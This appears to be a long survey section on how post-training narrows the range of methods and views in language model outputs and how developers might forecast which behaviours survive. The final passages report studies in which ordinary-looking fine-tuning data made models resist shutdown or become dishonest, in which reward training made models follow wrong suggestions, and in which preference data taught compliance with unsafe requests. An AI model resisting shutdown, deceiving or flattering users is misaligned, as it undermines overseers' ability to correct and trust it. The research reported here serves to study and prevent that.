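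The researchers tried the method in two small runs. Each run rewarded the model for favouring one side of one dimension and set a target for its views on another. In the first, the model's probability of choosing competitive achievement, the rewarded side, rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence between its views on hierarchy and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence from the target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral. The same language model judged the answers in training and in testing. The researchers did not measure whether the method preserves steerability.

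### Released models

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary released models had lost steerability. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks. In many of these, the model sees several answers from one person and must predict that person's next answer. It can do this only by adapting to the examples, because no answer is right for everyone.

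Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7, with no clear difference in most of the others. On tasks that test general knowledge and skills, also presented with examples, the instruction-tuned models did better more often than they did worse. Post-training had therefore made the models worse at using examples to move away from their usual answer, but not worse at using examples in general.

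The size of the drop depends on the measure. The table shows results for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The first figure in each cell is accuracy. The second is the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, a geometric mean computed from the reported loss.

| Version | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
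|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1%, 22% | 41.1%, 18% | 41.6%, 21% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4%, 2% | 40.6%, 1% | 39.4%, 17% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6%, 26% | 44.3%, 23% | 41.7%, 24% |

Accuracy fell by about two points or less, whereas it collapsed under one-sided training. But Gemma and Qwen became far too confident, putting almost all their probability on a single answer. This hardly affects a model's best guess about one person, but it would badly distort a simulated population.

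Spectrum Tuning, the remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose, is a form of SFT. Each training example contains a description of a task followed by many valid answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. It does best by spreading its probability over everything people might say when it has only the description, and by adapting to the earlier answers once it has seen some. The resulting models usually matched the base models' steerability on tasks left out of training, and sometimes exceeded it, but they did worse than the instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability.

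The researchers normally started from the base model, but they also tried training the instruction-tuned one. This reduced the average distance between its answers and the target distributions from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level as when they started from the base model. The model could therefore still be trained to give varied answers after ordinary post-training. But the training used about 39,000 sequences, so it may have taught the models this variety rather than uncovered what they already had.

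### Several views in one answer

Users may see just as many views even when a model's answers vary less. The 2024 paper *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity on open-ended questions has two harmless causes. Post-training suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text, and it leads models to combine in one long answer what the base model would have spread over several.

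Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer within that window. A single response also qualifies if it includes them all. By this standard, the even-handed paragraph about eating meat might represent the philosopher and the rancher better than either person's own answer would.

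In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models meet this standard. They asked a representative sample of 1,208 people in the US to rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants' opinions by these ratings and scored each answer by the share of groups it represented well enough. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. A typical answer therefore left out most groups, so merging views into one answer makes up for only part of any narrowing. The score doesn't show whether the models could have presented the missing views on request, or whether post-training had removed them.

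Neutral answers do not solve the problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between the benchmark's scores and political neutrality, so the more neutral answers tended to represent fewer groups. An answer that avoids taking sides can make both sides feel that it left out their reasons. The score also depends on whose views count as reasonable, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking who proposed the reference views and how the judges handled disagreement.

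The range of views can also shrink within a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written responses into separate claims and measures how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. So a rancher and a vegan who state their positions may each get a narrower answer than someone who asks the same question without stating one.

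## Solution strategies: fewer methods or fewer mistakes?

Unlike an opinion about eating meat, the answer to a mathematics problem can be checked automatically. Many of the answers a base model gives to such a problem are wrong, and the model loses nothing of value when it stops giving them. But reinforcement learning may also remove correct methods, so that a model that once tried both algebra and geometry tries only algebra on every problem.

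### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a test has ten problems, of which nine can be solved only by method A and one only by method B. On every problem, the base model tries A in 80% of its attempts and B in 20%, and the right method gives the correct answer half the time. Because A earns most of the rewards, RLVR trains the model to use A on every problem.

| | Success per attempt, nine A problems | Success per attempt, one B problem | pass@1 | pass@64 |
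|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 50% | 0% | 45% | 90% |

The trained model makes fewer mistakes on average but can no longer solve the tenth problem. If either method could solve all ten problems, the model could have dropped B without lowering its pass@64. Pass@k therefore reveals a lost method only when some problem requires it.

### Base models overtake at large k

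In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

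The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 made most of its gain in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Three of the six algorithms the team compared left pass@256 slightly above the base model's. RLVR therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, though it did when the model trained for a long time on a small set of problems.

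On AIME 2024, a US school competition with 30 problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, another trained model failed on four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and adds no new reasoning. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. The lists of solved problems are also weak evidence about methods, because two models can solve the same problem in different ways.

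Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model at every k.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems, so luck can account for much of a high pass@1024. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. Leaving aside one unclear case, the base model had given at least one valid solution to five out of six. The trained model had done so for four out of six.

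In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that luck matters much more than these small samples suggest. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller reasoning model checked each solution several times. The base model caught up as usual when only the answer had to be correct, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better evidence, because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was less apparent on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

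Although RLVR checks only the final answer, it can favour valid reasoning, because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose valid reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, and a fifth of the attempts are valid. In a large group, GRPO then gives the valid attempts an average advantage of 1.46 and the flawed ones −0.36. This explains why the model makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't help preserve a second method, because two equally reliable methods receive the same average reward.

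The stricter count also rejects incomplete reasoning, so part of the gap may come from trained models writing out steps that base models skip. The result weakens the claim that RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that the trained model reasons in ways its base model could not.

### Problems the model has never solved

If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are exactly the problems that would need new reasoning. Longer training, a wider range of problems or partial credit might solve this. Wen and colleagues cite two earlier studies of longer or larger-scale training. *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, although pass@k fell in some cases, and *AceReason-Nemotron* reported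 gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a more striking case, in which a model was trained on programming tasks it had never solved in the attempts allowed. Training first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions from zero to less than 1%. It then rewarded only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 steps, and then the model found the key strategy and its success rate rose sharply. Pass@k ended almost 100 percentage points above the starting model's.

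*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, in one case from 13% to about 80%, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. In one setting where the base model had done unusually well, training made it worse.

Several studies fall between these results, because they test whether a model can combine familiar steps in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that each required the answer to the one before. A four-billion-parameter model whose training included two-part problems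 reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the starting model. A model that already produces complete solutions can become more reliable. A model that can carry out each step but seldom combines them may learn a new combination, and a model that lacks a step needs other training first. In experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step did not improve when no complete solution appeared in training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made complete solutions appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

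### Mistakes removed and correct answers narrowed

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the diversity lost in post-training consisted of mistakes. They measured semantic diversity across all sixteen answers to a prompt, then across only the correct ones. For example, if the first score fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.22 to 0.10, the second fall would be 60% as large as the first. That would mean 60% of the loss was in diversity among correct answers and the other 40% came from removing errors.

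| Test | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

On the programming tests, most of the lost variety consisted of broken programs. IFEval checks format, so two correct answers may differ completely in content, and the 83.4% on that test mainly reflects narrower content rather than fewer ways of solving a problem. The score can only be computed for prompts with at least two correct answers, so it leaves out the problems that are hardest for a weak model. These figures also cover all of post-training, including SFT, so they don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

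Diversity among correct answers can be useful, for example in majority voting, where a program samples sixteen answers and returns the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly. The model with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other.

### The same method in different words

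All correct solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same result, so a measure of their semantic diversity mostly reflects differences in how the model wrote them. For example, two solutions may use the same method, with a line written as y = mx + b in one and as mx − y + b = 0 in the other. The scores from Karouzos and colleagues also exclude the reasoning before the final answer, where a model may have tried other methods.

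Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, classified the methods directly. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. People labelled 80 pairs of solutions by this definition. After light rewording, two solutions by the same method scored as further apart on standard measures of wording and meaning than solutions by different methods.

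For larger samples, they used GPT-5.2 as a judge, which agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. The last column below is the expected number of distinct approaches among sixteen correct solutions.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Distinct approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
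| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

Fewer mistakes cannot explain the drop in approaches, because the count included only correct solutions. Pass@32 rose at the same time, so a model can solve more problems while using fewer methods on each. However, the two measures come from different problem sets. Lee and colleagues counted approaches on 150 problems that even their smaller model could solve many times, and a model can lose a second method on such problems without losing accuracy.

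Rewarding variety during training did not reliably help. A method that rewards differences in wording kept its wording score high but left both models with about 1.5 approaches, fewer than ordinary GRPO did. When a language model was used to reward different approaches, the number fell to between 1.4 and 1.5 according to an independent judge. The trained model had learned to write solutions that the training judge classified as different but the independent judge did not.

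*DyJR* (2026) reports a larger loss of strategies. On 50 problems, with 16 attempts each, a judge found an average of 2.6 strategies per problem in the base version of Qwen3-4B and 1.3 after GRPO. The share of problems with at least two strategies fell from 78% to 12%. These counts include coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the loss may be an improvement.

Finished models can also produce methods that people have not listed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models with solutions from a competition mathematics website. All four produced fewer valid strategies than the human collection, especially in geometry and number theory. They also found valid strategies missing from it, mostly in combinatorics and probability. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning added or removed any strategies.

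### When different problems reward different methods

A model benefits from keeping two methods if each works better on some problems. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this using arithmetic on eleven numbers with scrambled labels. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a number. In inversion problems, it is given the result and must find the starting number. Forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order, suits evaluation problems. Backward reasoning, which undoes the operations starting from the last, suits inversion problems.

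The researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both methods on problems with two to five operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems with six to nine.

| Methods taught by SFT | Accuracy on short problems after SFT | Accuracy on long problems after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

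After SFT, the model that knew both forward and backward reasoning picked between them at random. GRPO taught it to match the method to the problem, which accounted for most of the improvement. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of its answers used forward reasoning. The model still used backward reasoning where it was needed, so the small number of backward answers did not mean that the method was disappearing.

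This differs from *Echo Chamber*, where one format took over, perhaps because any format could be used for any problem. Both methods were also more likely to survive here because SFT had taught them in equal shares, so nearly every group of eight attempts contained both. Models that knew only one method never discovered the other, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge in any run.

### Rehearsing what the model could already do

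Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute much of the fall in pass@k to forgetting. Their method collects answers from the starting model and sets aside the problems that model almost always solves. On those problems, the only training signal is a penalty for diverging from the starting model's correct answers. On the rest, training uses rewards without this penalty. The penalty is either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the two distributions' divergences from their midpoint.

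The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B trained to write database queries. BIRD is the test that matches the training data, Spider is another query test, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests.

| | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
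| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL, with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS, with rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Rehearsal preserved the model's mathematical ability, which the other methods damaged even though the training was unrelated to mathematics. It protected the model's ability to write database queries less well, since pass@16 stayed below the starting level on both tests. When Li and colleagues rehearsed every problem, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, lower than with GRPO.

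These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a forward KL penalty still lets the best-scoring response dominate. That finding applies when a reward competes with the penalty on the same prompt. Here the rehearsed problems carry no reward, so the optimum for them is to reproduce the old correct answers. The forward version therefore amounts to further SFT on the model's own earlier answers. Because the method changes several things at once, the table cannot isolate the effect of the divergence.

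*DyJR* makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only the divergence. Its method rehearses correct answers from the last few steps of training instead of from the starting model. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 34.1% with JS, 32.5% with forward KL and 29.4% with reverse KL, compared with 29.8% for ordinary GRPO. The forward and reverse KL figures come from single runs. The JS version also kept 2.2 strategies per problem, compared with 1.3 after GRPO and 2.6 in the base model. A model can therefore become more accurate without losing most of its strategies.

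### Proofs that nobody had written before

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and many trained for only a few hundred steps. In late 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved famous open problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026),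 and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who guided the approach, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

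These models were not just recalling solutions, because none existed. But the proofs do not refute the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model could do. Taken literally, that claim is almost impossible to refute, since a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. It is more useful to test whether a trained model solves only the problems its base model could solve in a feasible number of attempts.

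Long proofs make that version hard to believe at this scale. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 170. Training can therefore produce a new proof by making steps the base model could already take more likely, as in the experiments on combining skills.

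The proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since larger base models, better pretraining data, search and human guidance may also have helped. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the base models the same problems, tools and number of attempts. The proofs also provide little evidence about the variety of methods a model uses, because one successful method is enough to settle a conjecture. The same model might still use fewer methods than its base model on ordinary problems.

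## Can the survivors be predicted before training?

Developers usually find out which modes (methods, viewpoints and styles) have survived by training a model and sampling from it. A forecast made before training would use the base model, the reward and the training data to rank the modes by their share of responses afterwards. It would have to be more accurate than two simple guesses: that the most common mode stays the most common, and that the mode with the highest average reward becomes dominant.

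### From single responses to modes

At the optimum of the usual objective, the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled. Adding up the responses that belong to a mode m gives the mode's share:

π*(m | x) ∝ π_ref(m | x) · E_m[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

E_m is the average over the responses the reference model writes in that mode. The exponential comes before the averaging, so a few excellent responses can outweigh many mediocre ones.

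Suppose the reference model writes in two modes equally often. Every response in mode A scores 0.8. In mode B, 90% of responses score 0.5 and 10% score 1.0, so the average is only 0.55. A might be consistently competent rhyming verse, and B free verse that is usually weak. The table also gives B's effective reward, β log E_m[exp(r/β)], which is the constant score that would give B the same share.

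| β | Effective reward of B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.000002% | over 99.9999% |

A mode's effective reward is close to its average reward when β is large and approaches its best score when β is small. A leads until β falls to about 0.088. Ranking the modes by average reward would put A first every time, which is badly wrong in the last two rows.

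The formula starts from the reference model, which has already been through SFT, so a forecast from the base model also needs an estimate of what SFT will change. The simplest guess is that each behaviour's share of the model's answers moves towards its share of the example answers used in SFT.

### Sample, cluster, score, reweight

The formula suggests a way to forecast the survivors without training. For each prompt, the forecaster samples many responses from the reference model, sorts them into modes with a classifier, and scores each response with the reward model. The forecast for a mode's share after fine-tuning is its share of the sample multiplied by its average exp(r/β), rescaled so that the forecasts for all modes sum to one.

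Rare high-scoring responses are the hardest to account for in the forecast. At β = 0.05, more than 99.9% of B's weight comes from the 10% of its responses that score 1.0. A sample of sixteen responses from B has a 19% chance of including none of these, in which case the forecast for B is 0.2% instead of 85%. A classifier that mislabelled the best free verse as rhyming verse would cause a similar error.

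A larger sample solves the problem in this example but not in general. If only one B response in a thousand scored 1.0, B would still have a 96% share at β = 0.02, but a sample of 200 B responses would contain no high-scoring ones 82% of the time. But reinforcement learning also works from limited samples, so a forecast from a modest sample may predict the real outcome better than the exact optimum does.

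Errors in the reward model are less of a problem when the forecaster uses the same reward model as the training, because those errors also shape the trained model and so belong in the forecast. They do harm when the forecaster uses an earlier version or raters' opinions instead, because at a small β even slight differences in reward greatly change the shares. Training can also lead a model to write text unlike anything in the original sample, and the scores of the old responses are a poor guide to the scores of the new ones.

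Early stopping can reverse the ranking. In an idealised run, the log-probabilities of all responses move towards their optimal values in step, so the model passes through the optima for larger values of β. A quarter of the way through a run at β = 0.05, the shares match the optimum for β = 0.2 and A has 68%, but by the end A has 15%. Even a correct prediction of the optimum would therefore be wrong for a model whose developer stopped training early.

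The procedure also leaves out the feedback loop in which common responses get larger updates, so it would not have predicted the result of the run by Zhao and colleagues in which the less accurate of two solution formats became dominant.

### A forecast fixed before 54 training runs

At the start of the idealised run, average rewards alone determine which modes grow. A mode with share p grows at a rate proportional to p times the gap between its average reward and the overall average. This product is the covariance between belonging to the mode and the reward, and estimating it takes far fewer samples than estimating an average of exponentials.

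Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a forecast of this kind on features of style. Reward models often favour headers, lists and long answers, so developers edit the reward models, but they normally learn the effect only after a training run. The team made eight edited copies of one reward model, raising or lowering the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then ran 54 further training runs of 200 steps each, starting from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

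They fixed every forecast before the runs began. For each of the six starting models, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old and new reward models. They forecast that each feature would change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among responses to the same prompt. As a baseline, they used the more obvious method of deleting a feature from a response and estimating the incentive from how far the score drops.

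Both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across the six starting models. The covariance method explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the baseline deletion method. Nearly all of this difference came from length. A reward model that gave higher scores for headers also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them, and the deletion method did not capture this.

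The 82% figure leaves out two of the eight edits because many responses under them reached the length limit. It also depends on a scaling factor for each feature that the researchers fitted after the runs, so it measures only relative sizes. The researchers then kept those factors fixed and forecast the effects of replacing the reward model with three better ones. The forecasts explained 66% of the changes and were right about the direction in all seven cases where it was clear.

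Training stopped well short of the optimum, where the scaling factor would be about 1/β, or 200 here. The fitted factors were between 41 and 49. In separate runs of 400 steps, raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 cut the eventual change in formatting from 7.4 to 3.9 elements per response. That is a drop to about half, while the formula for the optimum implies a drop to about a quarter.

Some forecasts were also accurate only early in training. Wang and colleagues used the same method to predict how each edit would change the gap between the reward used in training and the scores of two stronger reward models. The predicted and observed rankings of the edits had a correlation of 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by the end of the runs. The predicted ranking held for the three replacement reward models.

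This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a reward-based forecast. It tested how a change in the reward would alter the headers and length of an already trained model's responses. Both features vary by degree, so the test did not cover the shares of modes. No study appears to have ranked a model's modes by the formula before preference fine-tuning and checked the ranking afterwards.

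Such a test would have to vary the starting shares and the rewards separately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses SFT to make a target behaviour more or less likely before reinforcement learning begins, and the same method could vary the starting shares. Varying the rewards would require modes with the same average reward but different best scores, because only those can distinguish the formula from a ranking by average reward.

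Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use a related covariance in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* to track behaviours that the reward does not target. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each prompt included an answer suggested by someone else. Only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

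Their calculation tracked this rise closely, but it needs the probabilities that the updated model gives to the earlier responses, so it can account for each step only after it has happened. In a simulation, they also found that a trait could not spread if none of the available responses showed it, even if it would have been associated with high rewards.

### What the base model held weakly

The formula also depends on the starting share. The more likely the reference model is to produce one response rather than another, the larger the difference in reward needed to reverse their order.

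*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) provides evidence from grammar by comparing base and post-trained models from six families on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, such as "remain" or "remains" in "Many details remain to be worked out". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

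The base version of Gemma 4 31B passed 92.7% of the pairs, and the model lost about a sixth of those in post-training. The median margin (the difference in log-probability between the two sentences) was 5.0 for pairs the model later lost and 8.0 for pairs it kept, or odds of about 150 to 1 and 3,000 to 1. In a random draw of one lost pair and one kept pair, the lost pair had the smaller margin 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure was higher in the other five families, up to 82.1%.

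Besides the margin, a pair's language and the grammatical form it tested helped predict whether it would be lost. At equal margins, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text on the web as in those with the most. This may be because post-training data come mostly from widely used languages. Pairs that tested rare grammatical forms were also lost more often. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of the pairs that tested the dual, a form for exactly two things, and 11.7% of those that tested the third person.

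Anyone could measure these margins before training, but Chen and Jumelet analysed them afterwards and made no predictions. Random disturbance would also produce their result, since small margins are the easiest to reverse in either direction. Post-training corrected about 39% of the few pairs that the base model failed. The test format may explain part of the loss, because the post-trained models received each sentence inside a chat template and the base models received plain text.

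*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models with higher pass@k generally also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, and suggests using the base score as a low-compute way to predict whether the training will be worthwhile. The same pattern would appear if reinforcement learning hardly changed the models, so the useful test is whether base pass@k predicts how much pass@k improves.

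*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. The preferences shifted, but in no consistent direction. Preferences that were more probable at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This is partly arithmetic, because a preference with a probability of 0.1% has little room to fall. A forecaster should still compare a predicted change with the drift that neutral data cause.

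### Reading the preference pairs

For DPO, a forecaster can compare the preferred and rejected responses directly. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, the open dataset used to train Olmo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples, then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split its activations into features. They grouped related features into concepts and measured how much more often each concept appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

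The researchers predicted that DPO would make concepts from the preferred responses more common. They then sampled responses from the models before and after DPO and measured the same concepts. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the observed changes. A second version, which made predictions for specific types of prompt, such as physics questions, explained 58% of the variation. Many of these types each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

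The method also found problems in the preference data. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the model did become more likely to comply with such requests after DPO. On speculative physics questions, the data rewarded going along with the user's framing, and the DPO model did this more than the SFT model.

The calculation uses only the preference data and the SFT model, so a developer can run it before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of training, but not with a simpler method. For formatting, counting bold text and tables in the two sets of responses might work nearly as well. They also tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci itself, which is easier than predicting behaviour on other prompts.

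The theory behind the method treats the reward as a sum of independent scores, one for each concept. At the optimum, each concept then raises or lowers a response's probability by its own factor. This assumption failed in the formatting experiments. When the researchers altered training to discourage one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the others usually became rarer too. A forecast for one style can therefore be wrong because of what the model learns about another.

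A method that relies on differences between paired responses also has no information to use when the two responses agree. In the common preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, both responses usually took the same stance, so the pairs would be of little use for predicting which viewpoints survive.

### Example answers with side effects

Supervised fine-tuning can change behaviour that the examples never mention. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and that Anthropic found this only after release. To produce many such cases, the researchers searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a 1.7-billion-parameter model one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting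 distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century.

They found 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. 72% of the datasets also increased the same behaviour in all five other models tested, which came from two families and had up to 14 billion parameters. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, so it makes sense to try to predict them from it.

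People found it hard to predict which behaviours a dataset would cause. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read a selection of the datasets without seeing the trained models, and picked which of eight behaviours each would cause. In 63% of trials, they picked one that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

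Both scores are less impressive when compared with always predicting the most common outcome. About 67% of the datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so someone who always predicted resistance would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often predicted it. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, against 12.5% by chance. The search had also favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. Some datasets did not have the same effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

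Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a forecaster for a similar task. Given a model, a set of examples and a type of misbehaviour, it estimates the probability that SFT will make the misbehaviour clearly more common. It combines four measurements:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs
- how consistently the examples push towards it, as judged by a language model that reads them
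- how strongly the examples push towards any misbehaviour
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way

The researchers fitted the weights on 12 weaker models and tested the forecaster on five stronger ones with new datasets. In 80% of comparisons, it ranked a case in which misbehaviour increased above one in which it did not, where chance is 50%. Leading language models that only read a sample of the examples and gave a probability scored between 48% and 65%. An open model that the team trained for the task scored 68%.

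The fourth measurement did worse than chance on its own, at 41%. Chen and Jumelet found that a base model's leanings help to predict which grammatical preferences it loses. Here those leanings barely helped to predict which misbehaviour the model would gain, and the data mattered far more. Models that already misbehave may also have less room to get worse.

The forecasts use nothing from the finished model, so this does test prediction before training. But it covers only SFT on about a thousand examples, and Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed no clear improvement in open-ended conversations.

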